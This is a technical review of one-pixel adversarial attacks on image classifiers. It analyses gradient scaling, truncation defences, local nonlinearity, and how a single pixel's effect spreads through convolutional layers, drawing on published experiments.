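Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same scaling holds for many deep networks at the start of training, including those with convolutional and fully connected layers and ReLU units. The length of each logit's gradient does not depend on the number of inputs, so the individual slopes are typically smaller for a larger image. The proof does not cover residual networks such as ResNet, and average pooling makes the gradients smaller than the theorem predicts.

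Going from 32 by 32 to 227 by 227 pixels multiplies the number of pixels by 50, so the effect of a typical pixel should fall by a factor of about 7. The strongest pixel's effect falls slightly less, because a larger set of pixels contains more extreme ones. Under the bell-curve assumption, its share of the gradient's length would drop from 7% to 1.3%. Su and colleagues' successful changes were larger on AlexNet than on CIFAR-10, averaging 158 steps per channel, but with that share they would move the image only about 0.014 along the gradient, roughly a fifth of the figure for CIFAR-10.

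Success rates are lower on ImageNet, as predicted, but this is weak evidence because ImageNet differs from CIFAR-10 in more than image size.

Training could undo a pattern that exists at the start. To test this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a similar network at each size. After ordinary training, the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. An image with 256 pixels per side has 64 times as many values as one with 32, so the average slope must have fallen by a factor of about 8. Training on adversarial examples weakened the growth, and enough of it stopped the growth entirely. The average slope at 256 pixels per side is then a sixty-fourth of its value at 32, and a single pixel would matter even less.

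Tanay and Griffin dispute the idea that more dimensions make adversarial examples worse. They point out that when an image has more pixels, the score grows along with the change an attacker can make to it, so their ratio stays constant. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels by interpolation, added some noise and trained a linear classifier at each size. The two sets of weights looked alike, and the change needed to fool the classifier on 99% of the digits was equally visible at both sizes, although its L2 length grew from 4.6 to 31, almost in proportion to the side length of the image.

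For single pixels, their experiment implies a steeper decline than the $1/\sqrt{d}$ rule. In the larger images, the boundary is nearly 7 times as far away and one pixel's share of the weights' length is about a seventh as large, so a single pixel covers about a fiftieth as much of the distance to the boundary. Their classifier has smooth weights that follow the shape of the digits, whereas an untrained network's slopes vary at random from pixel to pixel. On a linear account, one-pixel vulnerability should fall with image size in both cases, but how fast it should fall depends on which of the two a trained network resembles more.

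### Limiting what one pixel can add

Real pixels have a limited range. Without that limit, any pixel value with a nonzero weight could decide a linear classifier's output, because it would outweigh all the others once it became large enough. *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) builds on this observation to develop a theory of attacks that may change up to $k$ values by any amount. The paper gives every linear classifier an error of one half under such an attack, which is no better than guessing. But under the paper's own definition, the attacker sees the input and knows the right answer, and so could make any linear classifier with a nonzero weight wrong every time.

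Their remedy keeps the weights but changes how the products are added. The classifier sorts the products $w_k x_k$, drops the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest, and adds up the rest. Suppose there are five products, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, −0.2 and −0.3, and a positive sum means "dog". The ordinary sum is 1.5. If an attacker turns the −0.2 into −10, the sum falls to −8.3 and the label flips. With $k = 1$, the truncated sum leaves out the −10 and the 0.9, and the remaining three products add up to 0.8, so the label is still "dog".

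Delgosha and colleagues proved that if an attack changes at most $k$ values, the truncated sum after the attack differs from the untruncated sum before it by at most $8k$ times the largest product before the attack. This bound does not depend on the size of the attacker's change. Truncation therefore works well when a decision rests on many small contributions, since losing a few of them changes the sum little.

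They then applied the idea to a simple model of data with two classes, in which each of $d$ values carries the same faint information about the class, blurred by random noise. When $d$ is very large, a truncated classifier can neutralise an attack on somewhat fewer than $\sqrt{d}$ values, but no classifier can do better than guessing if the attack changes more than roughly $\sqrt{d}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which makes $\sqrt{d}$ about 55. At that size, however, their explicit error bound is above one half even for an attack on a single value ($k = 1$), so the theorem guarantees nothing.

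In a variant of the model, one value is more informative than the rest, and an ordinary classifier would give it a larger weight, making the gradient uneven. Delgosha and colleagues found that a classifier facing a large enough attack does better to ignore that value entirely, because the attacker gains more from it than the classifier does. Without an attack, ignoring it would only reduce accuracy. A network trained on unaltered photographs therefore has no reason to avoid relying heavily on a single informative pixel.

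In *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022) built truncation into neural networks. In a fully connected network for MNIST, they replaced the sums in the first layer with truncated sums that drop the ten largest and ten smallest products. In a VGG network for CIFAR images, they truncated just before the first layer, a step for which they had no theory. They counted how many pixels an attack had to change to fool each network, first within the normal range of pixel values and then within a range 100 times as wide.

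| Network | Median pixels changed, normal range | Median pixels changed, 100 times the range |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary sums | 13 | 1 |
| MNIST, truncated sums | 21 | 17 |
| CIFAR, ordinary VGG | 3 | 2 |
| CIFAR, VGG with truncation | 17 | 11 |

On MNIST, the attack needed to change only one pixel when values could go beyond the normal range, but thirteen when they could not. The limit made little difference on CIFAR images, where the attack needed a median of only three pixels even within the normal range. Truncation helped on both datasets and barely reduced accuracy on unaltered images. When Beliaev and colleagues also trained both VGG networks on adversarial examples, the network without truncation classified 87.7% of unaltered images correctly, and the one with truncation 87.3%. Under a three-pixel attack with the wide range, they classified 39.7% and 67.8% correctly, respectively.

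## What happens as one pixel's value is changed: the case for local nonlinearity

The estimates for a linear network assumed that the margin keeps its starting slope while a pixel's colour moves across half its range. If the slope changes on the way, a pixel can flip the label even though its gradient looked harmless, or do nothing despite a steep one. Nonlinearity was the earliest explanation of adversarial examples.

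### Pockets of low probability

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) suggested that the space of images contains "pockets" in which a network gives wrong answers. The pockets are so improbable that an ordinary test set almost never includes an image from one, yet there is a pocket close to virtually every test image. The researchers compared the pockets to the rational numbers, and thought that the high nonlinearity of deep networks made such pockets possible.

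Tanay and Griffin illustrate the comparison with an imaginary classifier that has to separate positive from negative numbers and gets only the rational numbers wrong. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes any random test. But there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every number, so a tiny change can always produce an error. Tanay and Griffin object that nobody had explained why a deep network would learn such a strange rule, or how the pockets would form.

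The comparison with rational numbers can't be literally true of a neural network. The margin changes continuously with the image, so if it is positive at one image, it is positive at every image within some small distance. Misclassified images can therefore be close to a correctly classified photograph, but not arbitrarily close, as rational numbers are to every real number.

Adversarial examples probably don't have to be improbable inputs, either. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) discusses an experiment on artificial data in which each class fills one of two concentric spheres. An attack that moved points only along their own sphere, where the data are dense, could still find adversarial examples. The paper also notes other evidence that seems to suggest the opposite. It is at least plausible that one-pixel changes produce improbable images,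 since few photographs contain a single bright dot unrelated to its surroundings.

Goodfellow and colleagues looked for small pockets of misclassified images by moving an image of a handwritten 4 along a straight line in image space and recording all ten logits. The line followed the fast gradient sign direction, which changes every pixel at once. The logits were visibly piecewise linear, and once the change was large enough, the wrong label persisted over a wide stretch of the line. The researchers concluded that errors occur in contiguous regions, "not in fine pockets".

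They also argued that isolated pockets would not explain why different classifiers make the same mistakes, because the pockets would have to occur in the same places in each classifier. When a deep network and a shallow linear classifier both misclassified an image designed to fool the deep network, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

The one-pixel results also suggest that the colours that flip a label seem to form solid blocks rather than fine pockets, even if those blocks take up little of the permitted set. On AllConv, about 0.7% of the permitted changes to a typical vulnerable image probably flip its label. On handwritten digits, a long run of consecutive grey values at the same pixel usually works.

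### A line with bends in it

A network can be nonlinear without having pockets. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose only the red value $r$ of one pixel changes. Each unit in the first layer receives a weighted sum of nearby pixel values, so its input has the form $a + wr$, which crosses zero at most once as $r$ varies. There the unit switches on or off, and the slope of the margin usually jumps. Between such jumps the margin changes linearly with $r$, so its graph consists of straight segments joined end to end.

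The input to a deeper unit follows a broken line as the pixel's value changes, so the unit can switch more than once. A max-pooling layer, which passes on only the largest of several values, adds a bend wherever a different value becomes the largest. The margin can also bend where a different wrong class becomes the runner-up.

A small example shows how the starting slope can mislead. Suppose the margin depends on the pixel's red value as

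$$m(r) = 1 + 2r - 6\max(0,\; r - 0.4),$$

and the pixel starts at $r = 0.2$. The margin there is 1.4 and its slope is +2. Turning red fully up to $r = 1$ should therefore raise the margin by 1.6, to 3.0. But at $r = 0.4$ a unit switches on and the slope drops to −4. The margin peaks at 1.8, passes zero at $r = 0.85$ and ends at −0.6. It has fallen by 2.0, and the label has flipped.

The gradient also gives the wrong direction in this example. Since the slope is positive at the start, a first-order attack would lower the red value to 0, where the margin is 1.0 and the label is unchanged.

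Adding one more unit, which contributes $+10\max(0, r - 0.9)$, makes the slope +6 from 0.9 onwards. The margin then falls to −0.2 at $r = 0.9$, returns to zero at about 0.93 and ends at +0.4. Now only red values between 0.85 and about 0.93 flip the label, so a search that tries only the corners of the colour cube, where red is 0 or 1, would miss this pixel.

For a broken line, the error of the first-order prediction has an exact formula. If a colour value rises from $a$ to $b$, and the slope jumps by $\Delta s_k$ at each bend $t_k$ on the way, then

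$$\text{true change} - \text{predicted change} = \sum_k \Delta s_k\,(b - t_k).$$

In the example with one bend, this is −6 × 0.6 = −3.6, the difference between the predicted end point of 3.0 and the true one of −0.6. An earlier bend matters more because the new slope applies over more of the distance. Bends in opposite directions can cancel, so a line with hundreds of small bends may still be nearly straight overall.

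### How many bends a pixel change crosses

In principle, a deep network's output can bend an enormous number of times along a line. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes a known construction that produces a zigzag with $2^n$ teeth from only $3n + 4$ units, or more than a million teeth from 64 units. But adding a little random noise to the weights destroys most of the teeth, so such networks are unlikely to arise by chance.

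Hanin and Rolnick proved that, for networks with random starting weights, the average number of linear pieces along a line segment is proportional to the number of units and to the segment's length. Their intuition is that a unit's input does not usually swing back and forth enough to cross its threshold many times, so each unit adds only a few bends wherever it sits in the network. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, reports that this linear growth holds regardless of depth and that later work found similar results for maxout networks, which are also piecewise linear.

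Hanin and Rolnick trained small fully connected networks on handwritten digits and counted exactly how many pieces lay along lines through the origin and a training image. Before training, the count was very close to the number of units. It fell slightly early in training and then rose, but always stayed within a small factor of its starting value. The average distance from an input to the nearest bend in any direction, multiplied by the number of units, was between 0.4 and 1.5. For a network with three layers of 64 units, that is a distance of 0.002 to 0.008.

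A one-pixel change is much longer than the distance to the nearest bend, but it rarely points straight at that bend. If each unit's slopes are spread evenly over the 784 pixels, changing one pixel approaches a typical unit's switching point about a thirty-fifth as fast as moving straight towards it would, and half of the units switch only if the pixel changes in the opposite direction. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one by 0.5 in the 192-unit network should cross about one to three bends. This estimate is rough because Hanin and Rolnick found that distances to the nearest bend vary over many orders of magnitude.

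Image classifiers have far more units. In the AllConv network that Su and colleagues attacked, the first layer has 96 units at each of 1,024 positions, about 98,000 in all. Each unit covers 3 by 3 pixels, so a pixel that is not on the image's edge feeds 9 × 96 = 864 of them. If they are ReLU units, changing one colour channel of that pixel can cause up to 864 bends in the first layer alone, though a unit switches only if the change crosses its threshold. Hanin and Rolnick say that their upper bounds extend to networks with any feed-forward wiring, but their experiments used only small fully connected networks.

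Bends are probably common as one pixel's value changes. How much they matter depends on how far the slope jumps at each bend and whether the jumps cancel out, so counting the bends is not enough.

### A limit on the error

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the error of the first-order prediction. Let $v$ be the change in a pixel's colour, $g_i$ the pixel's vector of slopes before the change, and $C$ the number of colour channels. Let $\lambda_i$ be a constant such that moving the colour a distance $d$ changes this vector by at most $\lambda_i d$.

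When the colour has covered a fraction $t$ of its path, the slopes differ from their starting values by at most $\lambda_i t\|v\|$. The margin's rate of change along the path is therefore off by at most $\lambda_i t \|v\|^2$. Adding this up over the whole path gives

$$|\Delta m - g_i \cdot v| \;\le\; \int_0^1 \lambda_i\, t\, \|v\|^2\, dt \;=\; \frac{\lambda_i \|v\|^2}{2} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_i C}{2}.$$

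The last step holds because each channel can change by at most 1, so the squared length of the change is at most $C$. For a colour image, the error is at most $1.5\lambda_i$.

For small changes this error soon becomes negligible, because the predicted effect shrinks in proportion to the length of the change and the error bound in proportion to its square. If each channel moves by one step out of 255 instead of across the full range, the predicted effect is 255 times smaller but the error bound is about 65,000 times smaller. This doesn't apply to a one-pixel attack, because its changes are large by design and changing fewer pixels does not make the remaining change any smaller. For changes of the average length that Su and colleagues found, the bound is still about $0.35\lambda_i$ to $0.58\lambda_i$, depending on the network.

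In the earlier example, a mid-grey pixel has slopes of 3, −4 and 2, and the margin is 4. The first-order prediction is a fall of 4.5, which exceeds the margin by 0.5. Each channel moves by 0.5, so $\|v\|^2 = 0.75$ and the error is at most $0.375\lambda_i$. The bound therefore guarantees a flip only if $\lambda_i$ is below about 1.33, which limits the change in the slope vector over the whole move to about a fifth of its length. A linear prediction of a narrow flip is thus unreliable even in a mildly curved network.

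The bound assumes that slopes change gradually, but in a ReLU network they jump. In the example with one bend, the slope goes from +2 to −4 at a single point, and no finite $\lambda_i$ can describe that jump. The paper treats $\lambda_i$ as a stand-in for how nonlinear the network is nearby, and compares first-order predictions with true changes in the margin instead of estimating $\lambda_i$.

### How good the predictions are

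The comparison covers 12 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks. One network in each group had ordinary training. The rest are "robust", meaning that they were trained to resist certain adversarial changes. For nine of the CIFAR-10 networks and all four robust ImageNet networks, these were changes of limited L2 or L-infinity size. The other two robust CIFAR-10 networks were trained against attacks that change few pixels.

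On each network, a search changed several pixels of an image and kept swapping them for others that lowered the margin further. The experimenters stopped it before step 100 and before step 1,000. At each stop, they set each pixel that the search was not changing to the extreme colour that was most harmful according to the gradient, then ran the network to find the true effect. Every column of the table except the fourth gives results from the later stop.

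| Networks | Correlation of predicted and true effect | Indicated colour is the best of eight | Guided swaps accepted, relative to random ones, before step 100 | The same, before step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | −0.09 | 23% | 1.8 times | 1.0 times |
| CIFAR-10, nine robust networks | 0.10 to 0.28 | 26–36% | 2.9–10.8 times | 2.1–4.6 times |
| CIFAR-10, two trained against few-pixel attacks | −0.29 and −0.13 | 13% and 11% | 0.6 times | 0.9 and 0.8 times |
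| ImageNet, ordinary training | −0.21 | 21% | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| ImageNet, four robust networks | −0.05 to 0.04 | 15–23% | 1.2–4.3 times | 0.5–1.6 times |

A correlation of 1 would mean the true effects rise in exact proportion to the predicted ones, and a correlation of 0 would mean there is no linear relation between them. Even the best value, 0.28, means the predictions account for only about 8% of the variation in the true effects. The correlation was slightly negative on both networks with ordinary training, which are the most relevant to the original one-pixel attack.

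Large predictions were no more reliable. The experimenters tested this on four robust networks by looking separately at the 0.1% of pixels with the largest predicted effects, which is one pixel per CIFAR-10 image and about 50 per ImageNet image.

| Robust network | Predicted change in margin | True change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | −0.074 | +0.020 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | −0.079 | +0.053 |
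| CIFAR-10, trained against changes of limited L-infinity size | −0.461 | −0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against changes of limited L2 size | −0.564 | −0.110 |

On the two ImageNet networks, changing the pixels predicted to lower the margin most raised it on average. On the CIFAR-10 networks, changing them lowered the margin, but only by a sixth to a fifth of the predicted amount. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* concludes that the pixels with the largest gradients are also the most nonlinear.

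This affects the linear account of one-pixel changes, which relied on a few pixels with unusually steep slopes. Such pixels do seem to exist. Kurtosis measures how far extreme values stand out from the rest, and for the predicted effects it would be roughly 4 to 7 under the bell-curve assumption. It was measured at 20 on the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and between 250 and 410 on three of the robust ImageNet networks. But if the steepest slopes are also the least likely to persist as the pixel's value changes, a pixel's share of the gradient overstates how much changing that pixel can affect the output.

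The nonlinearity seems to lie mostly within each pixel's own range of colours. The experimenters measured the effect of restoring one changed pixel while changing another, and compared it with the sum of the effects of doing each separately. The correlation was between 0.95 and 1.00 on every network. The effects of changing two pixels therefore nearly add up, as they would in a linear network, even though each effect is hard to predict from the pixel's slope.

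### What the gradient is still good for

The slopes still give some information about which colour is most harmful. For a linear network, that colour is always one of the cube's eight corners, and the signs of the three slopes determine which one. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, the corner indicated by the signs was the most harmful of the eight in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% for guessing. On the network with ordinary CIFAR-10 training, the figure was 23%. Only the two networks trained against few-pixel attacks were at about the level of chance.

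The signs of the gradient can be informative even when its sizes are not, because choosing a colour for one pixel requires only three signs. Choosing which pixel to change means ranking the predicted effects of about a thousand pixels on CIFAR-10, or 50,000 on ImageNet, and each prediction has its own error. A bend in the network's response that halves a pixel's effect leaves the best colour unchanged but can make the pixel's predicted rank badly wrong.

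Early in the search, the gradient also helped to choose pixels and colours together. Before step 100, gradient-guided swaps lowered the margin more often than random ones on 15 of the 17 networks, by a factor of up to 10.8. By step 1,000 this advantage had shrunk on all 15, and guided swaps were worse than random on three of the robust ImageNet networks. A search therefore benefits from using the gradient to propose swaps, as long as it checks each one. When the search accepted every guided swap unchecked, its failure rate rose by 9 to 29 percentage points.

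The gradient predicted the effect of restoring a changed pixel better than the effect of changing a new one. On the four robust ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for restoring a pixel and 0.06 to 0.12 for changing one. Both moves are equally large, so distance alone can't explain the difference. The gradient may predict the effect of these moves better when it is measured at an extreme colour than at the natural one. But the changed pixels were those the search had kept, so they may not be typical.

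All these measurements describe images in which several pixels had already changed and the search had already found many of the pixels that worked. A pixel that still had a large predicted effect at step 1,000 was often one that the search had tried without success or would have rejected. The measurements also left out images that already fooled the classifier. Both kinds of selection make the predictions look worse than they would be at the original photograph, and the gradient's larger advantage before step 100 is consistent with this. No comparable figures exist for unaltered images, where a one-pixel attack starts.

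### Sweeping one pixel's value

The most direct test would be to take a natural image, move one pixel through all its values and plot the margin. Nobody seems to have published such a plot for a one-pixel attack. All the measurements in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* use extreme colours. Croce and Hein come closer. Their attack starts by testing every pixel of the unaltered image at all eight corners of its colour cube. They use the results to choose pixels for attacks on several pixels, since changing one is usually not enough. Including the original colour, the test gives nine points per pixel, too few to show where the margin bends.

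The exhaustive search on handwritten digits tried every grey value at every pixel. Its published results cover labels, not margins, but labels alone could reveal nonlinearity. If the margin is a straight line, the grey values that flip the label form one unbroken run that reaches pure black or pure white. If a run reaches neither, the margin must bend at least once. Counting such runs would give a minimum for how often a label flip depends on nonlinearity, without requiring a new attack.

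The colours that succeed on colour images are weaker evidence. *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (2020) describes attacks on a classifier that detects dividing cells in tissue images. Among the changes that hid a dividing cell, pure yellow was by far the most common colour, with 2,214 cases, followed by pure white with 122. The others were yellow with slightly more blue. Pure yellow and pure white are both corners of the colour cube, where a linear network's most harmful colour would be. A margin that bends but keeps falling would lead to the same corners, so the result is evidence only against strong reversals like the one in the example with two bends.

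The size of the changes Su and colleagues found is also compatible with corner colours, but their search was biased towards extreme values from the start. They drew the first colour values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 127, so about a third fell outside the permitted range. If their program moved these to the nearest permitted value, many of the first candidates already had a channel at 0 or 255.

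Su and colleagues also plotted the true class's probability over the rounds of their search. It sometimes fell abruptly from one round to the next and sometimes declined smoothly. An abrupt fall may mean that the search found a better pixel elsewhere in the image, rather than that the network responded sharply to a small change in one pixel's value. Probabilities can also drop sharply when the margin changes steadily, because the conversion from logits to probabilities is nonlinear.

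### Failed predictions and their consequences

The measurements support the claim that nonlinearity makes the effect of a one-pixel change hard to predict. The claim that nonlinearity makes networks vulnerable to such changes is separate. Morshed and colleagues make a claim of this kind, attributing one-pixel flips to highly nonlinear decision boundaries close to natural images, but they don't measure the nonlinearity.

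Local nonlinearity can either reduce or increase the harm a pixel change does to the classification. For all four networks in the table of largest predicted effects, the true change was less harmful than predicted. At those points in the search, a perfectly linear network with the same gradient would have been easier to fool by changing the top-ranked pixels. The selection of failed candidates probably exaggerates this difference, but the data contain no evidence that nonlinearity makes changing the average pixel more harmful.

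But an attack needs only one pixel that works, out of a thousand or more. Even if bends weaken the effect of most pixels, they could make a few much more harmful than their slopes suggest, as in the example where the margin rises and then falls below zero. The low correlations are consistent with such pixels existing, but it is unknown whether they account for many successful one-pixel attacks.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued against nonlinearity as a cause of adversarial examples mainly on the grounds that linear classifiers are vulnerable too. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* cites their work as having shown that nonlinearity is not the cause. Their argument shows that adversarial examples can exist without nonlinearity, but a deep network could still have a second source of them. Tanay and Griffin add that the changes needed to fool linear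 classifiers on digits are much more visible than those that fool deep networks on photographs, and look roughly like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. They think such examples don't help explain why deep networks are so much easier to fool.

The right kind of nonlinearity may also help. A deep network can in principle keep its scores constant around each training image and still give different images different scores, which a linear classifier can't do. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a strongly nonlinear design, an RBF network, which responds confidently only near a learned pattern. When the fast gradient sign method changed every pixel by 0.25, this network misclassified 55.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 1.2% in its mistakes. A deep maxout network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The RBF network was much less accurate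 in general, so it is not a practical remedy.

One experiment could test whether nonlinearity creates the vulnerability to one-pixel changes or protects against it. For each correctly classified photograph, an experimenter would use the gradient to predict whether changing any single pixel could flip the label, then test the prediction by changing the pixels. Nonlinearity would be creating the vulnerability where a label flips although the linear prediction rules it out, and protecting the photograph where a predicted flip doesn't happen. An exhaustive search could settle every case on small greyscale images. For colour photographs, a verifier could confirm when no colour at any single pixel flips the label.

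## How one pixel's effect spreads through the layers

In the first layer, changing one pixel affects only the units whose filters cover it. To flip the label, the effect must pass through every later layer to reach the logits. One proposed explanation of one-pixel adversarial examples is that the effect spreads and grows on the way.

### From one pixel to a whole feature map

A convolution layer slides each of its filters across the image and records the results in a grid called a feature map, or channel. A 3-by-3 filter covers a given pixel from nine positions, so changing that pixel can alter nine values in each feature map. A second layer of 3-by-3 filters widens the affected block to 5 by 5, or 25 positions, and each further layer adds one position on every side. A unit's receptive field, the block of pixels that can affect it, grows at the same rate. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective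 Receptive Field* (2021) explains that three such layers give a unit a receptive field of 7 by 7 pixels.

At this rate, the effect of a pixel in the middle of a CIFAR-10 image would need 16 layers to reach every position. Pooling speeds up the spread. A 2-by-2 pooling layer shrinks the map by turning each block of four values into one, so the affected area takes up a larger share of it. A filter with stride 2, which moves two positions at a time, has a similar effect. The table shows how the effect of a pixel near the centre spreads through a small network with six convolution layers.

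| After | Size of feature map | Positions the pixel can affect | Share of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 3-by-3 convolutions | 32 × 32 | 5 × 5 | 2% |
| 2-by-2 pooling | 16 × 16 | 3 × 3 | 4% |
| Two 3-by-3 convolutions | 16 × 16 | 7 × 7 | 19% |
| 2-by-2 pooling | 8 × 8 | 4 × 4 | 25% |
| Two 3-by-3 convolutions | 8 × 8 | 8 × 8 | 100% |

These are the positions the pixel can affect. How much it affects them depends on the weights and the rest of the image.

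Suppose the pixel change raises the input of a ReLU unit by 1. If the input goes from −1.5 to −0.5, the output stays at 0. If it goes from −0.4 to 0.6, the output rises by 0.6, and if it goes from 0.3 to 1.3, the output rises by the full 1.

Maximum pooling works similarly. In a block with the values 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, raising the 0.4 to 0.8 has no effect, because 0.9 is still the largest. Raising it to 1.4 increases the output by 0.5.

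Neither operation can make a change larger than the largest change it receives. Filters can, because they add up changes from many places. In AllConv, for example, a second-layer unit directly above the changed pixel can receive changes from all 864 first-layer units that the pixel feeds. The total can be far larger than any single change if most of them push the unit's input in the same direction, but changes in mixed directions largely cancel out.

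### Why the middle of the block changes most

The effect is not even across the block. After two layers of 3-by-3 filters, the pixel is connected to the position directly above it by nine different paths and to each corner of the 5-by-5 block by only one. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out what happens with more layers. They started from a single unit and asked how strongly each pixel in its receptive field influences it. In a simple network with equal weights and no ReLU units, the influence approaches a bell curve with a standard deviation of

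$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

pixels, where $n$ is the number of layers and $k$ the width of the filters. With 15 layers of 3-by-3 filters, the receptive field is 31 pixels wide, but the standard deviation is only 3.2. About nine tenths of the influence comes from pixels within six steps of the centre, horizontally and vertically. Luo and colleagues call the region with a noticeable influence the effective receptive field.

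*How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) describes the same process in the forward direction. Under similar assumptions, a single bright pixel diffuses into a blur whose width grows with the square root of the number of layers.

Training widens the effective receptive field. When Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet without pooling on CIFAR-10, it grew considerably but still did not fill the 32-by-32 image, although the theoretical receptive field was 74 by 74. They also found that strides widen the effective field, while skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, narrow it.

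These measurements of influence use gradients, which describe the effect of tiny changes and can be a poor guide to large ones. Finding out how far a real one-pixel change spreads requires running the network on the original and altered images and comparing the results.

### Propagation maps

*Understanding the One-pixel Attack* makes this comparison for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Vargas and Su ran the network on the original and on the changed image and subtracted the feature maps from each other. If $F_{i,k}(a,b)$ is the value of channel $k$ in layer $i$ at position $(a,b)$, and $F'_{i,k}(a,b)$ is the same value for the changed image, the propagation map of that layer is

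$$PM_i(a,b) = \max_k \left| F_{i,k}(a,b) - F'_{i,k}(a,b) \right|.$$

The 2019 version of the paper left out the absolute value signs, which the 2020 workshop version includes. Without them, the map would miss any position where the pixel change only increased the features.

In a typical successful attack, the map began with a small spot around the changed pixel. The spot spread from layer to layer as its brightness rose and fell. In the last layer, the change strongly affected more than a quarter of the map. Vargas and Su scaled the brightness to each layer's largest value for the original image, so the brightest spots were places where a feature had changed by nearly that much.

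Taking the maximum over channels makes the effect look broad, because one strongly altered channel is enough to make a position look changed. If one channel out of 64 changes by 5 and the others stay the same, the maximum is 5 but the average is only 0.08. Vargas and Su also mapped the average over channels, and found that the change was concentrated in some of the channels and that its overall strength stayed about the same through the layers. There is therefore better evidence that the effect spreads than that it grows.

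### Failed changes spread too

Vargas and Su also moved the changed pixel to places where it no longer flipped the label. For a photograph of a cat, the effect faded and was almost invisible in the last layer. But for a photograph of a horse, it spread at least as strongly as in the successful example, and the network's confidence in the right label fell from 99% to 52%. For an airplane, the effect spread in a similar way, but the confidence fell only from 100% to 99%.

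The airplane may be a less striking case than it seems, because rounded percentages are a poor guide to the margin. If its original confidence was 99.9999%, the fall to 99% lowered the log-odds by about 9, twice as much as the horse's fall from 99% to 52%. If it was 99.6%, the log-odds fell by less than 1. The pixel may therefore have barely changed the score, or changed it a lot in an image that started far from the decision boundary.

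The averages are stronger evidence. The search succeeded on 318 of 1,000 images. Vargas and Su calculated the average change in every layer for the successes and for the failures, and the two averages were too similar to distinguish the groups. The failed changes tended to be further from the centre of the image and to spread more evenly.

The last step of the network explains how a large change can leave the label alone. In a standard ResNet, the final layer averages each feature map over all positions and gives every class a weighted sum of the averages. If the average of channel $k$ changes by $\Delta h_k$, the true class's lead over a rival class $j$ changes by

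$$\sum_k (w_{y,k} - w_{j,k})\,\Delta h_k,$$

where $w_{y,k}$ and $w_{j,k}$ are the two classes' weights for that channel. Suppose there are two channels, and the differences between the weights are 1 and −1. If both averages rise by 3, the effects cancel and the lead stays the same. If the first falls by 1 and the second rises by 1, the lead shrinks by 2, although the features have changed much less.

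A propagation map omits the direction of each change, the channel it occurred in and the original margin, all of which help determine whether the label flips. The pixel's effect must spread through the layers to the last one for the label to change, but it doesn't have to be widespread there. The effect also spreads in many attacks that fail.

### Moving the change to a neighbouring pixel

Vargas and Su then tested how much the pixel's exact position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images on two networks, the ResNet and the much older and smaller LeNet. For each successful attack, they applied the same change to one of the eight adjacent pixels, and separately to one pixel chosen at random from the whole image.

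| Network | Successful attacks | Same change at an adjacent pixel | Same change at a random pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 1,638 | 31.3% | 3.1% |
| LeNet | 2,934 | 33.1% | 4.9% |

The change was thus seven to ten times as likely to work on a neighbouring pixel as at a random position. Vargas and Su concluded that the vulnerable parts of a network are "neither neurons nor pixels but receptive fields". They reasoned that neighbouring pixels feed many of the same units, so changing either one should have much the same result.

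Adjacent pixels share many units. With 3-by-3 filters, each pixel affects nine first-layer positions, and two pixels side by side share six of them. After two layers they share 20 of 25. About two thirds of the neighbours still failed to fool the classifier, so sharing units is not enough. The filters apply different weights to the two pixels at each shared position. Making the same colour change one pixel over shifts the resulting pattern of changes by one position, where it overlaps different features of the image.

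The failures don't rule out a role for receptive fields. Many successful changes may only just flip the label, so a slightly weaker effect at the neighbouring pixel would not be enough. A different colour might also have worked there, but Vargas and Su tried only the original change.

They also argue that the similar rates on the two networks support their conclusion, since similar networks have similar receptive fields. But they call these networks "completely different", and LeNet has larger filters and far fewer layers than a ResNet. If receptive fields determined how often attacking a neighbouring pixel works, the two rates should probably differ.

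Another possible explanation is that the successful pixels and their neighbours usually lie on the same object, whereas many random pixels lie on the background. Comparing each neighbour with a more distant pixel on the same object would distinguish between the two explanations.

The test does show that vulnerable pixels come in clusters. Wang, Sun and Wang (2020) found the same pattern when they mapped the positions of successful changes in *Visualizing One Pixel Attack Using Adversarial Maps*, as did the exhaustive search on handwritten digits. How close an image is to the decision boundary also matters. Bytepawn's *MNIST pixel attacks with Pytorch*, a programmer's small experiment, found 69 vulnerable digits among 10,000. Most pixel positions allowed a change that fooled the network, but only in those 69 images.

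### The conflicting-saliency hypothesis

A saliency map marks the pixels to which a class's score is most sensitive, usually as measured by the gradient. Vargas and Su hypothesise that an adversarial change disturbs this map enough to change the label. The network's output would then depend on the changed pixel and its surroundings instead of on the object. They leave the question open.

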